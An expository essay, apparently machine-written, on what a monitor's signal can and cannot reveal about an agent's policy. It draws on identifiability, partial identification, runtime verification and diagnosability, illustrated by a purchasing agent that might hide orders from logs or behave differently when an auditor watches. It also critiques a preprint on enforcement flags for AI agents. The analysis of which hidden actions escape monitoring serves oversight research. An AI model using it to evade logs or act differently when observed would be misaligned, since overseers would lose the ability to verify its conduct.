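# What Observed Behaviour Can and Cannot Reveal About an Agent's Policy

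## The question and the terms needed to state it

An observer who wants to know whether an agent follows its rules usually sees only part of what the agent does. An agent here is any person, machine or program that receives inputs and takes actions. Auditors face this problem with employees, engineers with control systems, and now companies with AI programs that spend money on their behalf. A good record is enough to settle some questions about an agent's conduct. Other questions can only be narrowed to a range of answers, however long the record grows, and the record is irrelevant to some. Econometricians worked out much of the theory behind these differences in the 1940s, while studying markets.

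Take a purchasing agent that places 100 orders a month for a company, each with one of two suppliers, A and B. The company gives it four rules:

1. No order may exceed £10,000.
2. No more than 60 of the 100 orders may go to one supplier.
3. The agent's choices must not depend on whether an auditor is reading the log.
4. The agent must not choose a supplier for the sake of a commission.

The £10,000 cap concerns a single action, so anyone who sees an order and its amount can apply it. The supplier limit concerns the whole month. The 61st order to A breaks it, even though that order may look exactly like the 60th. The auditor rule depends on what the agent would have done had the auditor been absent, so applying it requires comparing two runs, and no single month contains both. The commission rule concerns the reason for a choice. Two agents may buy the same goods from A at the same price on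 the same day, one because A delivers faster and the other because A pays it a 2% commission.

### Policies, traces and signals

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action it could take after every possible history of inputs and actions. The policy therefore covers what the agent would do if A doubled its prices tomorrow, even if A never does. A *trace* is the full sequence of inputs and actions in one run. For the purchasing agent, one run is one month, and the trace contains every price quote and message it received and every order it placed.

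The observer rarely receives the trace itself. A *monitor* is the device or procedure that turns a trace into a *signal*, the part or summary of the trace that reaches the observer. The signal might be a log of all orders with their amounts, a monthly total, or a light that turns red when an order exceeds £10,000. Computer scientists often use the word monitor more narrowly. In lecture slides, Leucker (2013) defines it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A verdict is one kind of signal. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, uses the broad notion and counts full interaction traces, aggregated scores and other summaries as the evaluator's data. The observer works from the signal alone. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) takes it as an axiom that an evaluator observes a system's behaviour only as filtered through the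 evaluator's own perception, so two systems that differ only in what the filter removes give identical observations.

The *allowed set* is the specified set of traces, or of policies, that the agent is supposed to stay within. The cap and the supplier limit each define a set of traces. If a trace inside such a set gives the same signal as a trace outside it, the observer cannot decide from that signal whether the agent followed the rule. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that this failure occurs for one class of enforcement signals. The auditor rule defines a set of policies: those that give the same action probabilities for any two histories that differ only in whether the auditor is reading. If the commission rule means that the agent would have chosen the same supplier without the commission, it also defines a set of policies. If it is about motive in some further sense, it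 may not, because two agents could have the same action probabilities for every history and still differ in motive.

### One trace and the whole policy

"This trace was permitted" and "this policy permits only such traces" are different claims, but people easily infer the second from the first. The first means that one sequence of events belongs to the allowed set, while the second means that every trace to which the policy gives a positive probability belongs to it.

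Suppose the purchasing agent takes the cheapest quote for whatever the company needs, regardless of the amount. In March no cheapest quote exceeds £10,000, so an observer with the full log can be certain that the March trace satisfies the cap. But an agent with the cap built into it would have produced the same trace, so the log doesn't show whether the agent's policy satisfies the cap. In April the company needs a machine that costs £12,000. The first agent orders it, which the capped agent would not do. That order shows that the first agent's policy does not satisfy the cap, because one forbidden trace is enough to violate it.

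Computer science has separate disciplines for the two claims. Runtime verification, in Leucker's definition, checks whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Leucker (2023) contrasts this with model checking, which checks whether all runs of the system satisfy the specification. This condition is written L(S) ⊆ L(φ), meaning that every run the system S can produce is among the runs the formula φ allows. The checker needs a description of S from which to derive the runs. An observer who has only signals must first ask how much of such a description the signals could supply.

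### Identifiability

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, gave this question its name. He split inference into two steps, first from a finite sample to the probability distribution behind it, then from that distribution to the mechanism that generates it, and called the second step the identification problem. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, stated the problem in general form. In control engineering, *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) addresses the related question of how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure.

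Koopmans and Reiersøl define a *structure* as a mechanism with all its numbers filled in, and a *model* as the set of structures that the investigator regards as possible. Each structure generates exactly one probability distribution of the observed variables. Two structures are *observationally equivalent* if they generate the same distribution. A feature of the true structure is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every structure in the model that is observationally equivalent to the true one.

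For agents, we replace structures with policies and hold the monitor and the stream of inputs fixed. Two policies are then *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability distribution over signals. A feature of the policy is *identifiable* if an observer could work it out exactly from unlimited signals.

Suppose a haulier sends the company one delivery bill a month. Goods from A add a pounds to it on average, goods from B add b pounds, and the bill varies around a + b by random amounts whose distribution the observer knows. The observer sees only the bill. If a = 300 and b = 400, the bills average £700. If a = 500 and b = 200, they have the same average and vary in the same way, so the pairs (300, 400) and (500, 200) are observationally equivalent. The bills make the sum a + b identifiable, but not a itself.

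An observer with only ten bills has a second, more ordinary problem, because the average of those bills may miss £700 by a fair amount. Collecting more bills shrinks this error (a hundred times as many cut it to about a tenth) but does not reduce the uncertainty about *a*. To separate the two problems, Koopmans deliberately made the unrealistic assumption that the investigator knows the distribution of the observations exactly, then asked what would remain unknown. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the many meanings econometricians have since given "identification", points out that no estimator of an unidentified quantity can converge on its true value. More data of the same kind can therefore reduce sampling error, but resolving a failure of identification requires a different kind of data or an assumption.

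Prior opinion does not help either. Suppose an observer begins with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of (300, 400) over (500, 200). Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two pairs assign to the bills. That ratio is 1 for every possible series of bills, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind, on "frozen posterior odds", for rival models of a process in which an agent acts. An observer who initially favours a wrong model over an equivalent true one will keep favouring it, however much data the same behaviour generates.

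In a real case, researchers studying industrial accidents found that the number of accidents per person approximately followed a negative binomial distribution, and concluded that some people are more prone to accidents than others. According to *Statistical Identifiability*, an encyclopedia article, the concept of accident proneness arose from the false assumption that only a mixture of people with different underlying rates could generate such counts. A population of people who start out alike, but who each become more likely to have another accident after having one, can generate the same counts, so the counts alone could not establish that accident proneness was a lasting trait of individuals.

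### What assumptions buy

Koopmans's main example is a market in which the observer sees only the price p and the quantity q. With constants omitted, the demand equation is q + αp = u and the supply equation is q + γp = v, where u and v are unobserved shifts that average zero, α is positive and γ is negative. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and calls the result the demand equation. The prankster then adds two fifths of the true demand equation to three fifths of the true supply equation and calls the result the supply equation. If α = 1 and γ = −1, a one-unit rise in price lowers the quantity demanded by one unit in the true equation and by a third of a unit in the false one. The same rise increases the quantity supplied by one unit in the true equation and by a fifth of a unit in the false one. The false equations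 have the right form and the right signs, and every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies them, so no number of observations can expose the prankster.

An added assumption can make the demand curve identifiable. Suppose that rainfall affects supply, does not appear in the demand equation, and is statistically independent of the unobserved shifts. Any mixture of the two equations then contains rainfall, so it cannot be mistaken for the demand equation. The supply curve is still not identifiable. If rainfall in fact has no effect on supply, the demand curve is not identifiable either.

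Since identifiability always depends on a model, investigators may be tempted to choose a model that makes the quantity they care about identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersøl warned that the model should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and possibly on simplicity, but never on the wish to identify that quantity. The warning applies to the purchasing agent. An observer who reads logs only while an auditor is present can infer the agent's behaviour at other times by assuming that it stays the same, but that observer has then also assumed that the agent obeys the auditor rule.

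The observer may not need the whole policy, however. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability for any single feature. The definition uses a set of possibilities and two functions on it. One function gives what the observer would know under each possibility, and the other gives the feature the observer wants to learn. That feature is identifiable if it is the same in every possibility that matches what the observer knows. From a complete log of many months under stable conditions, an observer can work out the probability that an order exceeds £10,000 under those conditions, even though the log does not show what the agent would do in a shortage that never occurred.

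Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, apply the same idea to AI agents. They say an evaluation metric fails to identify a property if two policies score the same on the metric but differ in the property. In one example, two shopping agents recommend products, and the metric records whether the user buys. One agent recommends highly rated products whether or not they suit the user, while the other works out what the user wants. The user cannot inspect all the alternatives and buys in both cases. If the first agent used commissions instead of ratings, the example would match the purchasing agent's fourth rule.

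### Partial identification

We can sometimes learn something about a feature that is not identifiable. In the delivery example, if neither charge can be negative, a must lie between £0 and £700. Such a feature is *partially identified*, meaning that unlimited signals narrow it to a range but not to one value. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) built a method on this idea. He objected that treating identification as all or nothing pushes researchers towards whatever assumption yields a single number, and he proposed first asking what the data imply without such an assumption.

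His simplest result concerns missing data. Suppose the log captures 80 of the month's 100 orders, and 4 of those 80 exceed £10,000. Among the orders seen, the share of violations is 5%. For all 100 orders,

share of violations = 0.05 × 0.80 + x × 0.20,

where x is the share of violations among the 20 orders that nobody saw. The log gives no information about x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The true share therefore lies between 4% and 24%. Every whole percentage in that range is possible, so the bound is as tight as the log allows.

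The range is wide, but it settles some claims. Whatever happened in the missing orders, it is false that at most 3% of orders broke the cap and true that at most 30% did. Whether at most 10% did remains unknown. The same reasoning applies to the supplier limit. If 55 of the 80 visible orders went to A and 25 to B, then A received between 55 and 75 orders in all, and the observer cannot tell whether the agent kept to the limit of 60. Only a visible split of exactly 40 and 40 guarantees that it did.

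The *violation rate* is the probability that one order, or one run, falls outside the allowed set. If the log keeps missing a fifth of the orders and 5% of the visible ones break the cap, years of logs will make the estimates of that 5% and of the 80% visible share very precise, but the violation rate per order could still be anywhere from 4% to 24%. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the width of this interval equals the unseen share. A log that captured 95% of orders would cut the width from 20 percentage points to 5.

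The usual shortcut is to assume that the missing orders resemble the visible ones, which reduces the interval to a single value, 5%. Manski shows that data of this kind cannot refute the assumption, since the log is compatible with any behaviour in the missing orders. The assumption is reasonable if a network fault dropped records at random, but if the agent can choose a channel that bypasses the log, it comes close to assuming that the agent behaves well. Weaker assumptions narrow the interval less. For example, assuming that at most a quarter of the unseen orders broke the cap lowers the upper limit from 24% to 9%. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski adds that richer data can ease this dilemma without removing it. In this example, an invoice for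 any one of the 20 missing orders narrows the interval by one percentage point, whether or not that order broke the cap.

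## What a monitor's signal can settle

A monitor's signal can settle whether an agent kept a rule if the monitor never gives the same signal for a permitted trace and a forbidden one. Even a very small signal can meet this condition, and a very large one may not.

We assume for now that the monitor is deterministic, so each trace t always produces the same signal m(t). The signal *decides* the allowed set if some fixed rule, given only m(t), can correctly classify every trace the agent might produce as permitted or forbidden. Such a rule exists exactly when no permitted trace produces the same signal as a forbidden one.

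Suppose that trace t is permitted, trace u is forbidden, and both produce the same signal, so m(t) = m(u). The observer must then give the same answer for both traces. Either answer is wrong for one of them, so no fixed rule is always right. Now suppose that no such pair exists. Then the traces that produce any given signal are either all permitted or all forbidden, and the observer can give the answer that is correct for all of them.

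This same-signal criterion applies only to traces the agent might produce, so outside knowledge about which traces are possible can change the result. If the company knows that A sells only machines above £5,000 and B sells only parts below £1,000, it can use a log of amounts to tell whether the agent kept to the supplier limit, even though the log doesn't include supplier names.

A signal that fails the criterion may still settle whether the rule was satisfied in a particular month. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) describes an ideal monitor that gives "yes" if every trace compatible with the observation satisfies the rule, "no" if none does, and "?" otherwise. A real monitor is sound if it never contradicts the ideal one.

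### The cap and the supplier limit

Suppose a monitor flags each of the purchasing agent's orders above £10,000 and records nothing else. We can tell from the flags whether the agent kept to the cap, because a flag appears exactly when the agent breaks it. But we can't tell whether the agent kept to the supplier limit. If every order is for £1,000, there are no flags whether the agent places 55 orders with A and 45 with B, which keeps to the limit of 60, or 90 with A and 10 with B, which breaks it. Months with flags don't help either, because the agent can place any pattern of large and small orders with either supplier, so the verdict on the supplier limit is "?" every month.

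A monitor that records only whether each order went to A or B can separate the 55/45 month from the 90/10 month. Even the count of orders to A is enough, because the agent keeps to the limit exactly when that count is between 40 and 60. A log of the exact amount of every order cannot separate the two months, because the amounts don't show where the orders went.

A monthly total can produce any of the three verdicts on the cap. If the agent spent more than £1,000,000 on its 100 orders, at least one of them broke the cap, since 100 orders of at most £10,000 cannot add up to more. If it spent £10,000 or less, none did. In between, the verdict is "?". A total of £400,000 could come from 100 orders of £4,000 each, or from one order of £103,000 and 99 orders of £3,000.

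A "?" may become a definite verdict as more of the signal arrives. None of these monitors can check the auditor rule, because it compares what the agent does in two different runs.

### Damaged records

Real records often reach the observer damaged. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and drones lose some of their telemetry. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) cites both cases and develops a logic for records in which entries have been lost, repeated, swapped with their neighbours or replaced by other entries. The logic has one operator for what must be true given the signal so far and another for what may be true.

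When a signal can be damaged, one trace can produce several different signals. The observer can then always be right only if no permitted trace shares a possible signal with a forbidden one. Consider a log that gives the amount and supplier of each order. Swapped entries do no harm, because neither the cap nor the supplier limit depends on sequence. Repeated entries leave the cap decidable, because a second copy of an £8,000 order is still an £8,000 order, but they can inflate the count for a supplier. If entries are missing, a £12,000 order in the log still proves a violation, but a log without one doesn't prove that the agent kept to the cap.

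If any number of entries may be wrong, the log can't settle either rule. Ferguson and colleagues define each kind of damage as a change in at most one place and then allow that change to be repeated, so their logic can also express a limit on the damage. If at most one entry is wrong, some verdicts become possible again. Two recorded orders above £10,000 prove that at least one such order is real, and a recorded split of 55/45 means that the true count for A is at most 56.

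### A theorem about enforcement signals

Companies that deploy AI agents often place a filter between the agent and its tools to block or flag forbidden actions. *From Admission to Invariants*, an April 2026 preprint by Marcelo Fernandez, argues that these flags can never show whether an agent stays within the behaviour its operator approved at the start.

In the formal model, a trace is a finite sequence of actions from a finite list. The set of allowed traces, A₀, is fixed at admission, when the operator authorises the agent. The enforcement signal g is 1 if the filter finds a violation in the trace and 0 otherwise. The main assumption, *local observability*, is that the filter checks actions one at a time against fixed rules, such as a ban on certain tools, and does not consult A₀. The theorem states that if A₀ contains some traces but not all, no function of g can correctly determine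 whether every trace belongs to A₀ or not.

The proof constructs a pair of traces that violates the same-signal criterion. Fernandez takes any trace outside A₀ and replaces each flagged action, if there are any, with a harmless one. He argues that the resulting unflagged trace is still outside A₀. He then does the same to a trace inside A₀, which he says stays inside. Since g is 0 for both traces, it cannot decide A₀.

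The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the £10,000 cap is the purchasing agent's only rule, so that A₀ is exactly the set of unflagged traces. The theorem's conditions hold, since A₀ contains some traces but not all, and the filter checks orders one at a time without using A₀. Yet the flag decides A₀. The proof fails at the replacement step, because swapping a £12,000 order for an £8,000 one turns the forbidden trace into a permitted one. Fernandez assumes at this step that the original trace broke a rule about the trace as a whole, such as a minimum share of safe tools. He describes A₀ as depending on whole traces when he defines it, but the theorem's conditions do not include this.

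Adding the missing premise leaves little to prove. The proof also assumes that every trace in A₀ is unflagged. In that case, the theorem holds exactly when at least one unflagged trace lies outside A₀. For the supplier limit, one such trace is 90 orders to A and 10 to B, each for £1,000.

Fernandez also claims that every practical enforcement system satisfies local observability, which is too strong. A payment card with a monthly limit can be declined because of earlier purchases that month. A filter that keeps a count for each supplier could block the 61st order to A in the same way.

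To illustrate the theorem, Fernandez simulated an agent that took 300 actions, each chosen from a list of six that ranged from safe reads to risky delegation. At first about 75% of its actions were safe, 20% borderline and 5% risky. From step 50 the mix shifted gradually towards 15%, 75% and 10%. He measured the distance from the reference mix by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1. The divergence was 0.150 over the first 50 steps and 0.243 over the last 50, and the filter raised no flags.

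The filter could not have fired on this agent. It forbids two tools, neither of which is among the agent's six. It also forbids delegation chains deeper than ten, but this agent's chains have a depth of one. A filter that never fires gives the same signal for every trace, so the simulation illustrates the criterion but does not test a filter that the agent might trigger. The rise in divergence is also smaller than the final figure, because divergence was already 0.150 over the first 50 steps. Those steps follow the reference mix, so the 0.150 is not drift and may be chance variation in a short sample.

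Fernandez proposes storing the original mix of actions and comparing later behaviour with it. His score combines the divergence between the two with the average risk of the actions and the depth of delegation. The score can detect drift because it uses the actions themselves, which are a richer signal than the flags. *From Admission to Invariants* concedes that a richer signal avoids the impossibility result.

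The observer needs a fixed account of what is permitted as well as a richer signal. Fernandez also ran an anomaly detector that compared the same actions with the agent's own recent history, and its score fell from a peak of 0.388 to 0.270 as that history filled up with the new behaviour. Even with a fixed account, a comparison of action mixes ignores the order of actions, so it could not enforce a rule that the agent must read a file before deleting it.

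The preprint claims detection within 9 to 258 steps of the start of the drift. The 9 comes from a separate test on a live workflow. The 258 is the step at which the score crossed the alarm level of 0.20 in one of three simulated scenarios. The drift began at step 50, so the delay was 208 steps. In the other two scenarios, the delays were 206 and 80 steps. When Fernandez extended the three simulations to 1,000 steps, the delays were 744, 286 and 752 steps, all longer than the claimed maximum of 258. He reports no long run without drift, so we do not know how often the score would raise a false alarm.

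### Why analysis cannot add information

No analysis of the flags alone could have revealed the drift. If two traces produce the same signal, any score, chart or written assessment based only on that signal is the same for both. Ten years of cap flags would not help an AI model detect a 90/10 split if the flags are unrelated to the choice of supplier.

The *data processing inequality* makes this principle quantitative and extends it to noisy signals. Let X be the answer the observer wants, such as whether the month was permitted. Let Y be the monitor's signal, and let Z be anything that someone computes from Y alone. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The inequality is

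I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

To prove it, split what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z comes from Y alone. I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative, so I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

Suppose that an agent breaks the supplier limit in half of all months, and that a checker's verdict is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the agent broke the limit. The verdict carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the agent kept to the limit. If a clerk then miscopies 10% of the verdicts at random, the copy is wrong 18% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits.

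Fernandez states as a corollary that the enforcement signal leaves some uncertainty about membership of A₀. Even if we repair the theorem, this corollary rules out only perfect information. If an unflagged violation occurs in one month in a million, the flag may be almost as informative as the complete log.

Analysis can still be useful, because a log of a million orders may contain the answer in a form that nobody can read, and a good summary makes it readable. An analyst who also uses the suppliers' invoices is no longer working from Y alone, so the inequality does not limit what they can learn from the combined evidence.

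### When one monitor is better for every purpose

The complete log of orders is at least as good as the cap flags for any purpose, since anyone with the log can work out the flags. In such cases, Börgers (2023) says in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* that one experiment implies the other. But neither the cap flags nor the count of orders to A determines the other, and the observer needs both to decide both rules.

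The statistician David Blackwell gave a more general comparison for noisy monitors. He counted one monitor as more informative than another if, whatever decision the observer faces, the observer can use it to achieve any expected losses achievable with the other. Let P be the table that gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world for one monitor, and let Q be the same table for another. Q is a *garbling* of P if an observer could imitate Q's signals by randomly altering P's, without knowing the state. In symbols, Q = PM, where the table M gives the probabilities of the alterations. Blackwell's theorem is that P is more informative than Q exactly when Q is a garbling of P.

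One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If Q is a garbling of P, an observer with P can garble P's signals and act on the result as they would on Q's. For the other half, Börgers imagines a game in which a decider chooses how to act on Q's signals and an imitator chooses how to garble P's signals to resemble Q's. The decider's payoff is the expected loss from acting on the imitation minus the expected loss from acting on Q's signals.

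If P is more informative, the imitator can answer each choice by the decider with a garbling that keeps this payoff at or below zero. By Nash's theorem on equilibria, there is then a single garbling that does so against every choice. If the resulting imitation gave some signal a higher probability in some state than Q does, the decider could make the payoff positive by attaching a loss to that combination of signal and state. So no probability in the imitation is higher than in Q. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1 in both tables, the tables are identical.

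In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved the harder half only for questions with two possible answers and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof that did not restrict the number of possible signals. For questions with two answers, such as whether a month was permitted, the comparison depends only on false alarms and missed violations. One monitor is at least as good as another for every purpose if, at every tolerated rate of false alarms, it misses no more violations. Blackwell also proved that if one monitor's signals can be garbled to imitate another's, then any number of independent readings from the first can be garbled to imitate the same number from the second.

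In many pairs of monitors, neither is better overall. For example, a lenient monitor might never flag a permitted month but miss 10% of forbidden ones, while a strict monitor flags every forbidden month but also 10% of permitted ones. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) includes a pair with the same error rates. An observer who sees only the lenient monitor's signal can't imitate the strict monitor. Forbidden months can occur with or without a lenient flag, so the observer could catch them all only by flagging every month, including all the permitted ones. Imitating the lenient monitor from the strict monitor's signal fails for a similar reason.

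The choice between these two monitors depends on the cost of each error. Suppose half of all months are forbidden, a false accusation costs £8,000 and a missed violation costs £1,000. An observer who acts on the flags loses an average of £50 a month with the lenient monitor and £400 with the strict one. If the two costs were swapped, the observer would lose £400 with the lenient monitor and £50 with the strict one. Mutual information cannot settle the choice, because it is the same for both monitors when half the months are forbidden.

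A monitor with more mutual information can even be worse for a particular decision. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, recast here for the purchasing agent, three eighths of months are routine, and intervening in them makes no difference. Another three eighths contain unusual but permitted emergency orders, and the auditor gains one point by leaving the agent alone. The remaining quarter contain violations, and the auditor gains one point by intervening. Monitor X flags every violation month, a third of the routine months and a third of the emergency months. Monitor Y flags every violation month, two thirds of the emergency months and no routine months.

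Y carries about 0.66 bits of information about the kind of month, while X carries only 0.31. But the auditor's best average score is higher with X (0.5 points) than with Y (0.375 points), because X is better at separating emergencies from violations. Y is better at separating routine months from the rest, but that doesn't help the auditor.

These comparisons assume that the observer makes the best use of each signal. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) notes that this requires knowing or estimating how common each state is and how the monitor behaves in it. An observer who mistakes the strict monitor for the lenient one will treat every flag as proof of a violation. If half of all months are forbidden, one flag in eleven will lead to a false accusation.

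## Hidden events that must, or need not, show up later

A hidden action often has visible effects later. A supplier who takes an order by phone will normally send a bill, and an observer who knows how the supplier bills can infer the order from it. Control engineers have exact tests for whether such inferences always work. The tests check for two histories that differ in the hidden action but produce the same record forever, which extends the same-signal criterion to records that keep growing.

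### Hidden quantities

Rudolf Kálmán introduced *observability* for linear systems in 1960. A system is observable if someone who knows its equations can compute all its hidden variables from its outputs. Let x be a column of n numbers that describes the state of the system. Each month a fixed matrix A turns the state into the next one, and the observer sees only the output y, which a second matrix C picks out:

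xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ,  yₜ = C xₜ.

The outputs are then y₁ = Cx₁, y₂ = CAx₁, y₃ = CA²x₁ and so on, which are linear equations in the unknown starting state x₁. They have exactly one solution if the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Months after the nth add no new equations, because Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A. If the rank is below n, some non-zero starting state v produces an output of zero every month, so x₁ and x₁ + v give the same outputs forever.

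Suppose the purchasing agent has a standing order with supplier A that the log omits. Let h be the value of the month's delivery, which the observer cannot see, and let m be the company's debt to A at the start of the month, which the observer can see. The company pays off half the debt each month, the delivery adds h to it, and the agent cuts the standing order by 10% a month:

mₜ₊₁ = 0.5 mₜ + hₜ,  hₜ₊₁ = 0.9 hₜ.

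If the debt is £20,000 in March and £22,000 in April, then £10,000 of April's debt is left over from March, and the other £12,000 must come from the March delivery, so the standing order broke the £10,000 cap. In matrix terms, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.5, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix formed from them has rank 2.

Now suppose A bills the standing order to an account the observer cannot see. The visible debt halves each month, CA becomes (0.5, 0), and the rank falls to 1. The observer sees the same figures whether the delivery is worth £1,000 or £100,000, and so cannot check the cap.

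The rank condition tests whether the observer could compute h from error-free accounts, but it doesn't measure how much a bookkeeping error would change the result. If only 1% of the delivery's value reached the visible account, the rank would still be 2, but a £100 error would shift the estimate of h by £10,000. If two hidden standing orders shrink at the same rate and both add to the debt, the observer can compute only their total, as with the haulier's bills.

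### Hidden events

A phone call is an event rather than a quantity, so it needs a different theory. In the early 1990s, Ford wanted to diagnose faults in car components during driving, and Johnson Controls wanted to diagnose faults in heating and ventilation systems. Both had few sensors. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) recounts how these projects led Meera Sampath and four co-authors to define *diagnosability* in 1995.

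A hidden event f is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once f and at least n further events have occurred, every possible trace that matches the visible record contains f. In symbols, let P be the operation that erases hidden events from a trace. Then for every trace s that ends with f, and every continuation t of at least n events, every possible trace w with P(w) = P(st) must contain f. The same n must work for every s and t.

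Suppose the purchasing agent can phone A and place a £12,000 order that does not appear in the log. The observer sees logged orders and any invoice that matches no logged order. The table describes an automaton, a list of states and the events that lead from one to another.

| State | After a logged order | After an unmatched invoice | After a hidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no call yet | 0 | cannot happen | 1 |
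| 1: call made | 2 | 4 | cannot happen |
| 2: one order since the call | 3 | 4 | cannot happen |
| 3: two orders since the call | cannot happen | 4 | cannot happen |
| 4: invoice received | 4 | cannot happen | cannot happen |

In this *deadline model*, the invoice must be the first, second or third event after the call, and an unmatched invoice appears only after a call. The call is therefore diagnosable with n = 3. Two events are not enough, because a call followed by two logged orders leaves the same record as two logged orders without a call.

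In the *no-deadline model*, a logged order in state 1 leaves the agent in state 1, and the invoice may come at any time or never. After a call, the log can contain ordinary orders forever, just like the log of an agent that never phoned anyone, so the call is not diagnosable. An invoice would still prove that the call took place, but one may never come. If A never sent invoices for phone orders, the log could never prove the call, and the call would be *opaque*. Lafortune and his co-authors describe opacity as a strong version of the lack of diagnosability. Security researchers treat opacity as a goal, since the hidden event may be a secret the system should protect.

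A supplier might also invoice every call eventually but with no limit on the delay. The observer would learn of every call, but a missing invoice would never rule out an old call. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, gives an example in which every error eventually shows up, but with no limit on the number of steps this can take. In an ordinary finite automaton, if detection is certain to come eventually, it comes within some fixed number of steps, so Bollig's example needs an extra condition that excludes endless delay.

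### What a clean record proves

In the deadline model, three logged orders with no invoice show that the agent made no call before the first of them, though it may have called since. Bollig proves more generally that for a single observer who can count steps, every hidden error becomes known within D steps if and only if the observer of an error-free run can always rule out errors from D or more steps ago. So a company that can detect every violation within a fixed delay can also certify good conduct with the same delay.

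An observer can detect a hidden event just by counting steps. In another of Bollig's examples, the error produces a blank step where an error-free run would produce a visible event. If the agent normally logs something every hour but logs nothing during the call, an observer with a clock can identify the call from the gap.

With several observers, detecting every violation no longer guarantees that anyone can certify good conduct. Suppose the agent might phone either of two suppliers, A or B. One auditor sees only A's invoices, another sees only B's, and they do not share what they see. If both suppliers invoice promptly, one of the auditors will learn of any call. But an auditor with no unmatched invoices cannot rule out a call to the other supplier, so neither can certify that the agent made no calls.

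### Searching for a matching pair

We can test whether a hidden event is diagnosable by searching for two traces, one with the event and one without, that produce the same record however long they run. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) describes this search using two copies of the automaton, called a *twin plant*. A visible event must happen in both copies at once, while a hidden event moves only one of them. Every path through the resulting pairs of states represents two traces with the same record.

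The event is not diagnosable if these pairs contain a loop in which the event has happened in one copy but not the other. Checking for loops is enough because the number of pairs is finite. Two matching traces that run long enough must return to a pair they have already visited, and they can then repeat the same steps for ever.

In the no-deadline model, both copies start in state 0, written (0, 0). A hidden call in the second copy leads to (0, 1). A logged order in both copies then leads back to (0, 1), which is a loop, so the call is not diagnosable. In the deadline model, logged orders lead from (0, 1) to (0, 2) and then to (0, 3), where the second copy can produce only an invoice. The first copy cannot produce an invoice in state 0, so the search ends without a loop. The path also gives the delay, since two orders can pass before the records must differ.

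Jiang, Huang and colleagues developed a test of this kind in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (2001) because the computation required by the 1995 method grew exponentially with the size of the system. Yoo and Lafortune independently reached a similar result. The newer test checks pairs of states, and an automaton with 100 states has 10,000 pairs. The older method tracked sets of states the system might be in, and 100 states have about 10³⁰ such sets.

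An observer watching events as they happen still needs to keep the current set of possible states, but no earlier ones. Yin shows that updating this set after each event takes little computation, and the observer can read the verdict on the call ("yes", "no" or "?") from it.

For several observers who do not share records, the search has to follow one trace with the event and, for each observer, a matching trace without it. With 100 states, there can be a million combinations for two observers and a trillion for five. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of observers but grows quickly with that number. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, points out that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial method that works for any number of observers is very unlikely.

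Zhang mainly criticises a pair test that Moreira, Jesus and Basilio published in 2011. They claimed that it worked even for systems that can stop, or run for ever without a visible event. Zhang gives a small automaton that can do both, in which the hidden event is diagnosable but the test classifies it as not diagnosable.

Suppose the purchasing agent shuts down immediately after the call. No continuation of n events exists, so the definition imposes no requirement and the call counts as diagnosable. But if an agent that has not called can run silently for ever, the pair test finds a loop in which only the copy without the call moves, and wrongly counts this as an endless trace with the call. When silent loops are possible, Yin also requires the copy with the call to move during the loop. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) gives a polynomial test that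 needs neither assumption.

An auditor might still prefer the formally wrong answer in this case, since the agent could make the call and shut down before leaving any evidence. Zhang notes that a stricter definition also covers runs that end. Anyone relying on a certificate of diagnosability should therefore check whether the agent can stop before the evidence appears.

A company can sometimes make a hidden event diagnosable by changing the system. If its contract with A requires an invoice within three events of any phone order, and A complies, the no-deadline model becomes the deadline model. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, argue for this approach in engineering, where designers often build the controller and the diagnostic system separately.

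### Reading only part of the record

Adding probabilities to an automaton gives a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. If each event after the call in the no-deadline model has a 10% chance of being the invoice, the probability that the call stays hidden through 44 further events is below 1%. This probability approaches zero as the record grows, but no fixed number of events makes detection certain.

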